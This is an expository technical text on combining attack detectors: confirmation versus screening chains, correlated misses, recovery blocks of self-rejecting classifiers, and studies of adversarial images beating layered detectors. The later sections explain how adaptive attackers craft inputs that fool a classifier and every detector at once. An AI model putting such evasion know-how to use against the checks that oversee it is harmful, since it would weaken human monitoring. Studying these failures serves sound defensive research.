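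If only 50 people in the 100,000 are infected, the laboratory needs to run just 3,034 tests, but the chain still misses 18 of the 50. Confirmation chains require the least testing when positives are rare, as they usually are in attack detection. The security pipeline in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), for instance, reduces 422,509 events a day to 85 alerts before a language model reviews anything.

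### Lost coverage and lost evidence

Under the all-flags rule, running both detectors on every input doesn't catch the attacks that A misses. B would flag 8 of A's 10 misses, but the system rejects an input only when both detectors flag it, so it would still accept the same 28 attacks. The lost coverage comes from the rule, so changing only the arrangement adds 9,415 runs of B without catching any more attacks.

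Because of the extra runs, the log in the parallel arrangement contains 196 inputs that B flagged and A cleared, of which 8 are attacks and 188 are benign. Somebody who examined them would learn the kinds of attack that A misses and, before switching to the one-flag rule, could work out how it would have performed.

A confirmation chain leaves no such entries. If attackers find a new method that gets past A, the number of rejections falls, just as it would if there were fewer attacks.

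### The screening chain and conditional detection rates

A screening chain sends B the inputs that A cleared, which here are 10 attacks and 9,405 benign inputs. This saves little computation, because B still checks 94% of the traffic. If the detectors are independent, B catches 8 of the 10 attacks, bringing the total caught to 98.

If the covariance among attacks is 0.05, both detectors would flag 77 of the 100 attacks. B would flag 80 in all, so it would catch only 3 of the 10 that A misses. B's detection rate in the chain is therefore 30%, although it catches 80% of attacks on its own. If false alarms are independent, B still wrongly rejects another 188 benign inputs, or about 63 for each extra attack caught, instead of about 24.

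The general formulas for B's conditional detection rates are

$$P(\text{B flags}\mid\text{attack, A clears})=t_B-\frac{c}{1-t_A},\qquad P(\text{B flags}\mid\text{attack, A flags})=t_B+\frac{c}{t_A}.$$

With $c=0.05$, B catches 30% of the attacks that A clears and 86% of those that A flags, compared with 80% of both groups when $c=0$. The drop is much larger than the rise because A clears only 10 of every 100 attacks and flags the other 90, so a change of five catches shifts the rate far more in the smaller group. B's standalone score is therefore a poor guide to its value behind a good first detector in a screening chain.

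It can even lead an engineer to choose the wrong second detector. Suppose detector D catches only 50% of attacks but is independent of A. Placed after A, D would catch 5 of the 10 remaining attacks, while B would catch 3. To find this out, the engineer has to test B and D on attacks that A misses, and collecting 100 of those takes about 1,000 attacks.

*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) gives a medical example with figures chosen to resemble mammography followed by an MRI scan. The second test catches 86% of cancers when used alone. In the series, 31% of cancers get past the first test and 9% get past both, so the second test catches 22 of every 31 that the first missed, or 71%. Ringham and colleagues warn against comparing a rate measured in a series with one measured on a test used alone.

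### Likelihood ratios in a chain

In return for its lower coverage, a confirmation chain has the higher precision of the all-flags rule. One flag multiplies the odds of an attack by the detector's likelihood ratio, $t/f$. If the two detectors are independent within attacks and within benign inputs, B's rates are the same on the inputs that A flagged as on any others. A second flag therefore multiplies the odds again. Starting from odds of $\Omega$,

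$$\Omega\ \longrightarrow\ \Omega\,\frac{t_1}{f_1}\ \longrightarrow\ \Omega\,\frac{t_1}{f_1}\cdot\frac{t_2}{f_2}.$$

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to red-teaming, in which software attacks a language model on its owner's behalf and a scorer labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The paper's example assumes that 5% of attempts succeed and that a simple pattern-matching scorer flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it flags 45 successes and 285 failures, so only 14% of its flags are correct.

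The example then adds a judge that flags 85% of successes and 10% of failures, and gives it only the 330 attempts that the scorer flagged. About 38 successes and 29 failures remain, and precision rises to 57%. A flag from the scorer multiplies the initial odds of success, 1 to 19, by 3, and a flag from the judge multiplies them by 8.5, which gives 25.5 to 19. Coverage falls from 90% to 76.5%. These are predictions from assumed rates, so they show how the mechanism works but not how well any real pair of scorers performs.

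B's flags are much less precise in a screening chain than in a confirmation chain because a smaller share of the inputs B receives are attacks. If the detectors are independent, B's likelihood ratio is 40 in either chain. In the confirmation chain, 90 of the 585 inputs B receives are attacks, and 88% of the inputs it flags are attacks. In the screening chain, only 10 of the 9,415 inputs B receives are attacks, and the share among those it flags is 4%. A reviewer who handles B's flags therefore needs to know which chain they came from.

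If the detectors are dependent, the second ratio has to use conditional rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{second flags}\mid\text{attack, first flags})}{P(\text{second flags}\mid\text{benign, first flags})}.$$

Shared false alarms can greatly reduce precision because they increase the ratio's denominator, which is small to begin with. If the judge in the red-teaming example repeated half of the scorer's false alarms and assessed the rest independently, it would flag 55% of all the scorer's false alarms instead of 10%, and precision would be about 20% instead of 57%. If the judge always gives the same verdict as the scorer, the ratio is 1 and the judge's flag adds no information.

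### Whether two prompts to one model count as two detectors

Noumi and colleagues warn that a scorer and a judge built from the same model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. They call such a pair "one detector with extra latency" and recommend using a different provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check.

The available measurements only partly support this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five small open-weight models judge which of two answers was better. They prompted each model in two ways, once to choose an answer directly and once to score each answer. On the RewardBench dataset, the errors of judges that shared a model but had different prompts were less correlated on average (0.136) than those of judges built on different models (0.214).

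On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the result reversed, and judges that shared a model had the higher correlation by 0.19. The low figure on RewardBench may also be partly due to biases specific to one prompt. When asked for a direct choice, the Mistral model was right 97% of the time if the better answer came first and 27% if it came second. A judge like that can be of little use even if its errors are fairly independent of another judge's.

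Using models from different providers doesn't guarantee independence either. Hossain and colleagues also tested leading commercial models and found an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 for nine models from seven families that classified whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture, but also if they are individually accurate. The lowest average in Hossain and colleagues' comparison was 0.07, between leading commercial models and small open-weight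 ones on RewardBench.

If A's and B's misses in a screening chain were correlated to the same degree, B would catch about 6 of the 10 attacks that A clears at a correlation of 0.136, but only 3 at 0.42. Two prompts therefore don't always act as one detector, but neither a new prompt nor a new provider justifies assuming that misses are independent.

None of these studies involved an attacker, and judging answers is a different task from detecting attacks. They also don't give separate correlations for attacks and benign inputs, which an engineer would need to choose between the two kinds of chain.

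### Bias when nobody checks the cleared inputs

Measuring the dependence between detectors requires knowing which inputs were attacks, but analysts often investigate only what the system flags and treat everything else as benign. If a screening chain of A and B catches 93 attacks, those 93 are the only known attacks. The chain appears to have caught every attack, and A appears to have caught 90 of 93, or 97%. If A and B were independent, the chain would catch 98 attacks, and A would appear to have caught 90 of 98, or 92%. A therefore looks better when B misses more of the same attacks, because fewer of A's misses are discovered.

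The bias is worse in a confirmation chain if analysts investigate only the final rejections. They then know only about attacks that both detectors flagged, so both detectors appear to catch every attack.

Ringham and colleagues calculate the size of this bias for cancer screening. They assume that women with two negative tests get no biopsy, except for a random 10% who have a procedure that reveals their true condition. With the figures above, the second test would appear to catch 96% of the cancers that reached it, when it really catches 71%. They also cite a breast-screening trial in which both tests missed 81 of the 335 cancers, which were discovered only because of an additional follow-up period.

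The bias can also make the worse of two tests look better, as it does in an example from *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*. One test scored 43 people with the disease above its cutoff, but the study counted only 23 of them. The others never had the invasive procedure that would have confirmed their illness, whereas everyone above the other test's cutoff did.

Statistical models can sometimes fill in the missing cases, but only with extra assumptions. Some of the methods that Fanshawe and colleagues review assume that the association between two tests is equally strong in ill and healthy people. For adversarial detectors, this would mean assuming that the tendency to miss the same attacks is as strong as the tendency to raise false alarms on the same clean inputs, and there is little reason to expect that.

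### Remedies and their costs

Three common changes reduce the losses in a confirmation chain. An engineer can lower A's threshold so that more attacks reach B, reject inputs with very high A scores without running B, or send B a random sample of the inputs A cleared. The table compares these changes, assuming independent detectors and the same bell-shaped score distributions as in the earlier comparison of rules.

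| Design | Attacks caught (of 100) | Benign inputs rejected (of 9,900) | Inputs that B checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confirmation chain | 72 | 10 | 585 |
| Lower threshold for A | 78 | 38 | about 1,990 |
| Direct rejection on a high A score | 81 | 20 | about 530 |
| Lower threshold and direct rejection | 87 | 48 | about 1,940 |
| Random 10% of cleared inputs also go to B | 73 | 29 | about 1,530 |

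In the second row, A's threshold is low enough to catch 98% of attacks, but A also flags 19% of benign inputs, and B's workload more than triples. Coverage is still below 80% because B must also flag an input for it to count as detected.

Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, recommends a similar design for tropical diseases, with a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one second. In her example, the first test catches 95% of infections and wrongly flags 15% of healthy people, and the second catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%. If they are independent, the pair catches 76% and wrongly flags 0.15%. In a survey of 1,692 uninfected children, a test that wrongly flags 1% would produce about 17 false positives on average, and the pair two or three. The design therefore suits a programme trying to show that a disease has gone, but not an operator whose main worry is missed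 attacks.

Direct rejection stops attacks that A flags but B would have cleared. The table assumes a second, higher threshold for A that only 0.1% of benign inputs exceed. About 43 attacks exceed it and are rejected without going to B, so the chain can catch more than B's 80%, and B has fewer inputs to check. Direct rejection also adds about 10 false rejections, because B can no longer clear those inputs. The 10 attacks that A clears still get through, so it helps to reduce A's lower threshold as well. With both changes, the chain catches 87 attacks and rejects 48 benign inputs, whereas A alone catches 90 attacks and rejects 495 benign inputs.

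Fanshawe and colleagues describe a related rule in medicine, "believe the extreme", under which only patients whose first result is unclear get a second test.

Sending B a random sample of the inputs A clears adds little coverage. If B's flag is enough to reject a sampled input, a 10% sample catches 0.8 more attacks on average and adds 942 inputs to B's workload. Sampling is mainly useful for auditing what A lets through. Each attack found in a random 10% sample represents about ten among the cleared inputs.

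The estimate is very rough at first. If there are eight such attacks among the cleared inputs, the sample will contain none of them 43% of the time. To find ten, the operator would need 12 or 13 batches of 10,000 inputs, and somebody would have to examine about 250 flagged inputs to tell the attacks from the false alarms. The audit would still not reveal attacks that B also misses. To find those, people would have to label a random sample of inputs that neither detector flagged, and only about one in 4,600 of these is an attack.

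## Recovery blocks for classifiers that can reject their own output

A recovery block made of classifiers is a kind of confirmation chain. The first classifier either classifies the input or rejects it, and only rejected inputs go on to the next classifier. Unlike a detector, each classifier can supply an answer, so an input that leaves the chain early has been classified, possibly incorrectly.

Khokhar and colleagues build recovery blocks from fail-controlled classifiers, which can reject their own output when it appears to be wrong. The surrounding system can often handle a missing output better than a wrong one. For example, a car that can't read a road sign can check its GPS data or alert the driver to take over.

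### Right, wrong or rejected

Suppose a classifier on its own is right on a share $A$ of inputs and wrong on the other $1-A$. A check that rejects doubtful answers removes a share $r_c$ of inputs from the correct answers and a share $r_w$ from the wrong ones. This leaves three possible outcomes:

$$a = A - r_c \ \text{(right)}, \qquad e = (1-A) - r_w \ \text{(wrong)}, \qquad r = r_c + r_w \ \text{(rejected)}.$$

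Adding them up cancels $r_c$ and $r_w$, so $a+e+r=1$. The share $e$ is the residual error, the wrong answers that still get out.

In one of the paper's experiments, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) was wrong on 12.3% of network records. With a check on its inputs, it was right on 75.2% of records and wrong on 2.6%, and the check rejected the other 22.2%. The check caught 79% of the wrong answers, and 44% of the answers it rejected were wrong. These two figures correspond to coverage and precision, with wrong answers counted instead of attacks.

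The same five researchers wrote earlier that a fail-controlled classifier is never more accurate than the classifier inside it (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024). This is true of a check on a single classifier, because the check can only remove answers. A recovery block can be more accurate, because an alternate may be right where the main classifier would have been wrong.

### One input through the block

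The block handles an input as follows:

1. The main classifier predicts a class, and its check decides whether to trust the prediction.
2. If the check trusts it, the block outputs the prediction and stops.
3. Otherwise the first alternate classifies the same input and runs its own check.
4. This continues until some member trusts its own prediction. If the last alternate rejects too, the block rejects the input.

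Each classifier here has its own check, and the checks may differ in quality, whereas a classical recovery block applies the same acceptance test to every version.

The block rejects an input only if every member rejects it, so it applies the all-flags rule to the members' doubts. Its rejection rate can't exceed that of the member that rejects least. If the members behave independently, the block's rejection rate $R$ and residual error $E$ are

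$$R = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_m, \qquad E = e_1 + r_1e_2 + r_1r_2e_3 + \cdots + r_1\cdots r_{m-1}e_m.$$

(Melliar-Smith's formula for undetected wrong results is the two-member case in which the test never rejects a good result.)

Suppose the main classifier and the alternate are independent, and each is right on 85% of inputs, wrong on 5% and rejects 10%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the main classifier gets 850 right, gets 50 wrong and passes 100 to the alternate. The alternate gets 85 of those right, gets 5 wrong and rejects 10. In total, the block gets 935 right, gets 55 wrong and rejects 10. A perfect alternate would get all 100 right, but the block would still output the main classifier's 50 wrong answers, because those inputs never reach the alternate.

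Whatever the dependence between members, $E$ is at least $e_1$, and adding a member to the end never lowers $E$ or raises $R$. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the alternate receives only inputs on which the main classifier was uncertain.

The order of the members doesn't affect which inputs the block rejects, but it does affect whose answer gets out. With two independent members, putting member 1 first gives fewer wrong answers if

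$$\frac{e_1}{1-r_1} < \frac{e_2}{1-r_2},$$

that is, if a smaller share of the answers it gives are wrong. Khokhar and colleagues recommend something slightly different: start with members that have low residual error and potentially high rejection rates, and end with members that rarely reject. They point out that if the first member hardly ever rejects, the block behaves almost exactly like that member alone.

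### Disagreement and double fault

The paper uses three measures to choose the members of a block. *Disagreement* is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different outputs, with a rejection counting as an output of its own. *Double fault* is the share that both get wrong, and *double reject* is the share that both reject. Here is an invented example with two classifiers, X and Y, ten inputs and two possible classes:

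| Input | X | Y | Block with X first | Block with Y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | rejects | right | right | right |
| 8 | rejects | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

X and Y disagree on inputs 6, 7 and 8, so disagreement is 0.3. Double fault is 0.1 (input 9) and double reject is 0.1 (input 10).

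Disagreement is a poor guide to how much an alternate will help. With X first, the disagreement on input 7 turns a rejection into a correct answer, the one on input 8 turns a rejection into an error, and the one on input 6 makes no difference because Y never runs on it. With Y first, X adds nothing. The block gets three inputs wrong with X first and two with Y first, although all three measures are the same in either order. Double reject is more directly useful because, for two members, it equals the block's rejection rate.

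### The other eight designs

Five of the paper's nine designs add a check to a single classifier. A self-checking classifier has a built-in measure of trust. A watchdog timer rejects an answer that took unusually little or too much time. An input processor examines the input and can reject it without running the classifier. An output processor rejects an answer if the classifier's probabilities show too much uncertainty.

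A safety wrapper can monitor the classifier before, during and after it runs. In the experiments, the wrapper applied the one-flag rule to two detectors, an input check and an output check, and rejected an answer if either raised a flag.

The other four designs combine several fail-controlled classifiers. They are the recovery block, voting, weighted voting and stacking. The last three run every member on every input. Voting outputs a class if at least $k$ of the $n$ members agree on it and otherwise rejects. If $k=n$, a single dissenting member causes a rejection, so a unanimous vote also resembles the one-flag rule. Stacking trains another classifier to turn the members' outputs and trust scores into a final answer. In a recovery block, a confident mistake by the main classifier is final, but in the other three designs the other members' outputs can still change the answer.

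### Results on tabular data

Khokhar and colleagues tested the designs on three tabular datasets: CICIDS18 (network intrusions), ARANCINO (software errors) and MetroPT (control-system failures). The task in each was to tell normal records from anomalies. They removed some kinds of anomaly from the training data, such as oil leaks in MetroPT, so that the classifiers would not know them. Unknown records made up 20% of the test set for CICIDS18, 12% for MetroPT and 8% for ARANCINO.

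The five main classifiers were a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which also combines trees), naive Bayes and logistic regression. Two other algorithms, Extra Trees and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), served as input checkers. The output check rejected an answer if the classifier gave it a probability below 80%, a threshold chosen after looking at the results.

The results for logistic regression, with Extra Trees as the input checker, show what the one-flag rule does in a safety wrapper. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong answers, then the percentage of rejections:

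| Dataset | No check | Input processor | Output processor | Safety wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | 24.5 / 0 | 19.3 / 22.2 | 1.7 / 62.1 | 1.5 / 72.3 |
| MetroPT | 15.0 / 0 | 2.5 / 12.6 | 13.2 / 5.6 | 1.3 / 17.6 |
| ARANCINO | 13.8 / 0 | 8.6 / 6.6 | 10.4 / 10.9 | 6.0 / 15.6 |

On CICIDS18, the output check alone catches 93% of the wrong answers, so adding the input check lowers the error rate by only another 0.2 points and raises the rejection rate by 10 points. On MetroPT, adding the output check to the input check halves the remaining error and raises the rejection rate by 5 points. In both cases, the benefit of the second check depends on how many wrong answers the first one misses.

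The paper concludes that an input processor suits a system that tolerates omissions, and that a recovery block performs better when accuracy is the priority. The first conclusion fits the tabular results. With a random forest and Extra Trees, the input processor cut wrong answers on MetroPT from 12.6% to almost none by rejecting 12.6% of records, and nearly all of the rejected answers would have been wrong. On ARANCINO, it cut wrong answers from 6.2% to 1.8% by rejecting 6.6% of records. On CICIDS18, however, more than half of the rejected answers would have been right, as noted above.

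The second half has weaker support. The paper charts the accuracy of the recovery blocks without printing the values, and reports only that they gave about as many correct answers as an ordinary random forest. Stacking was the only design that raised the number of correct answers, because its final classifier learned that a rejection by the members usually means an anomaly. It came close to perfect accuracy on MetroPT.

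### Inside the tabular recovery blocks

The published rates for the individual members say more about the blocks than the charts do. Khokhar and colleagues built one block with four members and another with a fifth added at the end. These are the members in order, with rates averaged over the three datasets:

| Member | Classifier | Input checker | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety wrapper | Logistic regression | Extra Trees | 2.9% | 35.2% |
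| 2. Safety wrapper | XGBoost | LDA | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| 3. Input processor | Random forest | LDA | 2.7% | 15.9% |
| 4. Input processor | Decision tree | Extra Trees | 1.6% | 13.8% |
| 5. Output processor | Decision tree | none | 10.4% | 0% |

The first four members share two input checkers, LDA and Extra Trees. Member 3 answers any record that LDA clears, and member 4 answers any record that Extra Trees clears, so the block can reject a record only if both checkers flag it. When both do, members 1 and 2 also reject it, because each contains one of the checkers. The four-member block is therefore an all-flags rule with two detectors, and the output checks don't affect which records it rejects. Its rejection rate is the rate at which members 3 and 4 both reject, which the paper gives as 11%. That is more than 80 times the 0.13% expected if the four members rejected independently.

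The block's residual error is at least member 1's 2.9%. Since the block also rejects 11% of records, it can be right on at most about 86%. Member 4 alone is right on 84.6% and wrong on only 1.6%, so the three extra classifiers raise accuracy by at most one or two percentage points and produce more wrong answers.

Much of the trouble comes from the order of the members. Khokhar and colleagues sorted the four members by rejection rate, which put the one with the highest residual error first. About 4.5% of the answers member 1 gives are wrong, compared with 1.9% for member 4. On ARANCINO, member 1's residual error is 6.0%, so a block in this order can hardly improve on the random forest's 6.2%. Khokhar and colleagues report that the four-member block turned many wrong answers into rejections, which is more plausible for MetroPT, where member 1's residual error is 1.3%.

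The fifth member is a decision tree, which always reports a probability of 1 in this setup, so neither it nor the five-member block ever rejects. On MetroPT, the Extra Trees checker flags practically all the oil leaks, and 99.5% of the decision tree's answers that the checker rejects are wrong, so the tree must misclassify almost every oil leak. The four-member block rejects 98% of the oil leaks. The five-member block passes those same records to the decision tree and outputs its answer.

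### Images and unknown inputs

The image experiments used photographs of flowers, faces and food from the Flower, FER2013 and Food-101 datasets. The neural networks AlexNet, DenseNet121, VGG11 and InceptionV3 served as main classifiers, while ResNet50 and GoogLeNet checked the inputs. About a fifth of each test set consisted of unknown images, which the researchers made by rotating photographs, changing their colours, adding noise or using generative networks and an adversarial method.

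The advice about input processors no longer fits here. Averaged over the three datasets, an input processor around DenseNet rejected 3.2% of images and got 18.1% wrong, while an output processor around the same network rejected 32.7% and got 5.1% wrong. The recovery block with that input processor added as its last member behaved much like plain DenseNet, with few rejections and many errors. Voting gave the fewest wrong answers, both here and in the experiments overall.

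The paper also reports the percentage of unknown inputs that each design rejected:

| Design | CICIDS18 | ARANCINO | MetroPT | FER2013 | Flower | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input processor | 83 | 82 | 100 | 99 | 83 | 86 |
| Output processor | 0 | 4 | 0 | 90 | 32 | 26 |
| Safety wrapper | 78 | 50 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 89 |
| Recovery block | 73 | 48 | 98 | 82 | 19 | 12 |
| Recovery block with added last member | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 17 | 11 |
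| Voting | 83 | 82 | 100 | 90 | 37 | 25 |
| Weighted voting | 78 | 49 | 98 | 100 | 80 | 86 |
| Stacking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 22 | 20 |

A design that rejects few unknown inputs may still perform well if it classifies them correctly. Stacking rejected no oil leaks on MetroPT and still had nearly perfect accuracy, so it must have labelled most of them as anomalies. The five-member recovery block also rejected none but misclassified nearly all of them.

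The difference between the two kinds of voting is harder to explain. Khokhar and colleagues weighted each member by one minus its residual error, which gives the five tabular members weights between 0.90 and 0.98. Weights that similar can break a tie, but two members still can't outvote three. The gap on ARANCINO, 82% against 49%, probably comes from another difference in how the two designs decide to reject.

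The input processor's figures are less reliable than they look, for two reasons. First, the paper names the algorithms behind the input checkers but doesn't say what data they were trained on to recognise unknown inputs. If that data included examples of the supposedly unknown anomalies, the reported rates would be too high. Second, the image figures conflict with each other. Unknown images are a fifth of the test set, so an input processor that rejects at least 83% of them must reject at least 16% of all images, but the paper gives an overall rejection rate of 3.2%.

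### Whether any of this covers adversarial inputs

Khokhar and colleagues made the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases a classifier's error. They pooled these images with the rotated, noisy and recoloured ones and gave no separate result for them, so the rejection rate on adversarial images could be much higher or much lower than the 83% for all unknown flower images. CICIDS18 doesn't provide a separate adversarial result either, because its intrusions are network attacks that the classifier is supposed to recognise, and nobody altered the records to fool it.

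The method also computed its changes from the main classifiers alone, without the checks. An attacker who knew about the block would look for an input that the first member misclassifies but accepts, or one that the first member rejects and a later member misclassifies but accepts. The experiments don't measure how hard either kind of input would be to find.

Khokhar's doctoral thesis (2026) presents the same experiments and also pools the adversarial images with the rest. Khokhar describes the simulated unknown inputs as illustrative, not exhaustive, and cautions against ranking the designs firmly because the results have no confidence intervals.

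## Detectors for altered images, alone and combined

Unlike Khokhar and colleagues, several research groups tested combined detectors only on adversarial images, in studies published between 2017 and 2022. Their figures cover attacks and classifiers from those years, not current ones.

Combining detectors usually catches more fixed attacks, which alter an image to fool the classifier and ignore any detectors. It has helped much less against adaptive attackers, who know about the detectors and look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detectors.

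Most of these studies use the same few fixed attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method (BIM) take many small steps. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for a very small change that still fools the classifier.

### Parallel modules in CuRTAIL

In 2017, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, in *CuRTAIL*, proposed running several "defender modules" alongside a classifier. They form a parallel arrangement, and there are two kinds:

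- A latent module is a copy of the classifier, retrained so that the images of each class form a tight cluster in one of its hidden layers. It flags an image that lands far from the cluster for the class the classifier predicted.
- An input module stores typical small patches from the training images of each class. It tries to rebuild the incoming image from the patches for the predicted class, and flags the image if the copy is poor.

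The security parameter controls how readily a latent module flags an input. At 1%, the boundary around each cluster excludes 1% of the genuine training images, so the module will wrongly flag roughly 1% of benign inputs. A higher value tightens the boundary and catches more attacks.

The effect of adding modules depends on the combining rule. If four latent modules each flag 1% of benign inputs, the one-flag rule would reject between 1% and 4% of those inputs. By default, CuRTAIL takes a weighted average of the latent modules' outputs, giving more weight to layers that amplify small changes, so an extra module need not add false alarms. Rouhani and colleagues report that more modules improved detection on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each latent module takes about as much computation as the classifier itself.

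Their main experiments used one module of each kind and the one-flag rule. The table gives the percentage of benign images rejected at four levels of coverage. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and the ImageNet test also used only ten classes.

| Attack and dataset | 90% caught | 95% caught | 98% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, MNIST | 2.8 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
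| Carlini–Wagner, ImageNet | 7.9 | 7.9 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 33.1 | 40.8 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 |

Catching the last few attacks greatly increases false rejections. If 100 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were Carlini–Wagner attacks, catching 99 of them instead of 90 would add about 2,850 false rejections.

The input module helped most against FGSM, which makes larger changes than the other attacks. The latent module could detect much smaller changes. The two modules complement each other, so they suit the one-flag rule, at least for fixed attacks.

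Rouhani and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to deceive all the modules at once, and show that most images made to fool the classifier did not also fool the modules. But all the attacks in their experiments targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show how hard it would be to find an image that fools the classifier and both modules.

### Observer networks and a rule that does not fit its results

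A combined detector can also require more than one flag. Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, attached four detectors to different layers of a classifier and rejected an image if at least two flagged it. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the percentage expected under this rule if the detectors were independent, calculated from their four published individual rates.

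| Attack | Best single detector | Two flags out of four | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.5 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| PGD | 82.4 | 85.4 | 96.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 80.1 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepFool | 87.9 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

The combination beat the best single detector every time, but by much less than it would have if the detectors' misses were independent. On PGD it missed 14.6% of attacks, over four times the 3.3% expected under independence. Some overlap in misses is unsurprising, since all four detectors read the same network's internal signals. The combination falsely flagged at most 6 in 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 12 in 10,000 clean MNIST images.

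Sivamani and colleagues also tested pairs of detectors, and say that both detectors in a pair had to flag an image. The published figures are inconsistent with this. On FGSM attacks on MNIST, the first detector caught 91.2% and the fourth 98.0%, but the pair reportedly caught 98.5%. Under an all-flags rule, the pair could catch no more than the weaker detector's 91.2%.

The one-flag rule doesn't fit either. Under that rule, a pair catches at least as many attacks as either of its detectors alone, but on DeepFool attacks the same pair caught 87.8%, less than the fourth detector's 88.5%. Averaging the detectors' outputs before deciding could produce both results. Whatever the explanation, the pair figures can't be used to judge an all-flags rule, and the two-out-of-four figures may not follow their stated rule either.

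The test also favoured the defence in two ways. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detectors, and the researchers trained and tested the detectors on the same type of attack. They left testing on unseen attacks for later work.

### Three weak detectors against an adaptive attacker

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations against an attacker who knew everything about them. One combination used the one-flag rule to join three detectors that different groups had proposed. The first is a network that examines the image, the second is a network that examines the classifier's inner layers, and the third is a statistical test of how unusual the image looks in the classifier's last hidden layer.

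The study measured how much an attacker has to distort a CIFAR-10 image. Distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Successful attacks had an average distortion of 0.11 without any detectors and 0.18 when they had to get past all three, an increase of about 60%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a distortion of 0.18, if spread evenly, would shift each value by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too small a change for anyone to notice.

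The same study attacked feature squeezing, a defence that classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours, and a smoothed copy, then flags the image if any two of the predictions differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy against fixed attacks on MNIST, but the study's adaptive attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image it was tried on.

On MNIST, the attack needed 23% more distortion to beat the full defence than to beat colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it needed less distortion for the full defence (0.601) than for colour reduction alone (0.945). A perfect attacker should hardly ever find the full defence easier to beat, because an image that passes the full defence must get nearly the same wrong prediction with and without colour reduction. The attack on colour reduction alone therefore probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked. All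 these distortions, including the 0.18, are best treated as upper limits on what an attacker needs.

To find out why the three detectors added so little, the study built attacks against each one separately and tried them on the other two:

| Attack built to fool | Also fooled the image network | Also fooled the inner-layer network | Also fooled the statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | – | 43% | 96% |
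| Inner-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Statistical test | 21% | 18% | – |

These figures put limits on how often an attack aimed at one detector beats all three. An attack on the image network fools the inner-layer network 43% of the time and the statistical test 96% of the time, so it must fool both between 39% and 43% of the time. For an attack on the inner-layer network, the range is 43% to 51%. An attacker who didn't know about the other two detectors would therefore still get past all three nearly half the time.

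Attacks built against either network nearly always beat the statistical test too, but attacks built against the statistical test usually fail against the two networks. Adding the statistical test to the image network would stop only 4% of the attacks built against that network.

### Dependence that the attacker creates

The covariance between two detectors depends on the attacks they face, which were fixed in the earlier arithmetic. An adaptive attacker will choose attacks that every detector misses.

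Suppose three detectors each catch 95% of fixed attacks, independently of one another, and none of the attacks tailored to beat them. If half of all attacks are tailored, each detector catches 47.5% overall. An engineer who knew only that figure and assumed independence would expect the one-flag rule to catch 85.5% of attacks. It would catch about 50%, because the attacks that one detector misses are mostly tailored, and the other detectors miss those too.

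The detectors in this example are independent on any fixed attack. Their dependence comes entirely from the mixture of attacks, so it changes whenever attackers change their methods. Measuring the covariance on last year's attacks is still worthwhile, but it is of little use for predicting the covariance under attackers who have since studied the defence.

### A stronger combination of three

*Adversarial Example Defenses* used detectors that were individually weak. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tried to do better with a classifier and three detectors designed together. The first detector measures the distance between an image and its reconstruction, and the second checks whether the two get the same class. The third makes a reconstruction for every possible class and flags the image if the one for the predicted class isn't the closest to it.

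Only the distance detector has an adjustable threshold, so under the one-flag rule the operator can't reduce false rejections below the rate at which the other two detectors flag clean images. That made training important, because without extra training to keep an image and its reconstruction in the same class, the class-comparison detector flagged 33% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

The paper compares the combination with two single detectors on CIFAR-10, all set to reject 5% of clean images. The figures are undetected rates, the percentage of all attack images that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection:

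| Defence | Carlini–Wagner | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 0.1 | 97.8 |
| Classifier-based detector | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| Three detectors together | 4.6 | 28.9 |

The ranking reversed completely when the attacker knew about the defence. The combination went from the worst of the three against the fixed attack to by far the best. An engineer who had tested only the Carlini–Wagner attack would therefore have picked a detector that was weaker against an informed attacker.

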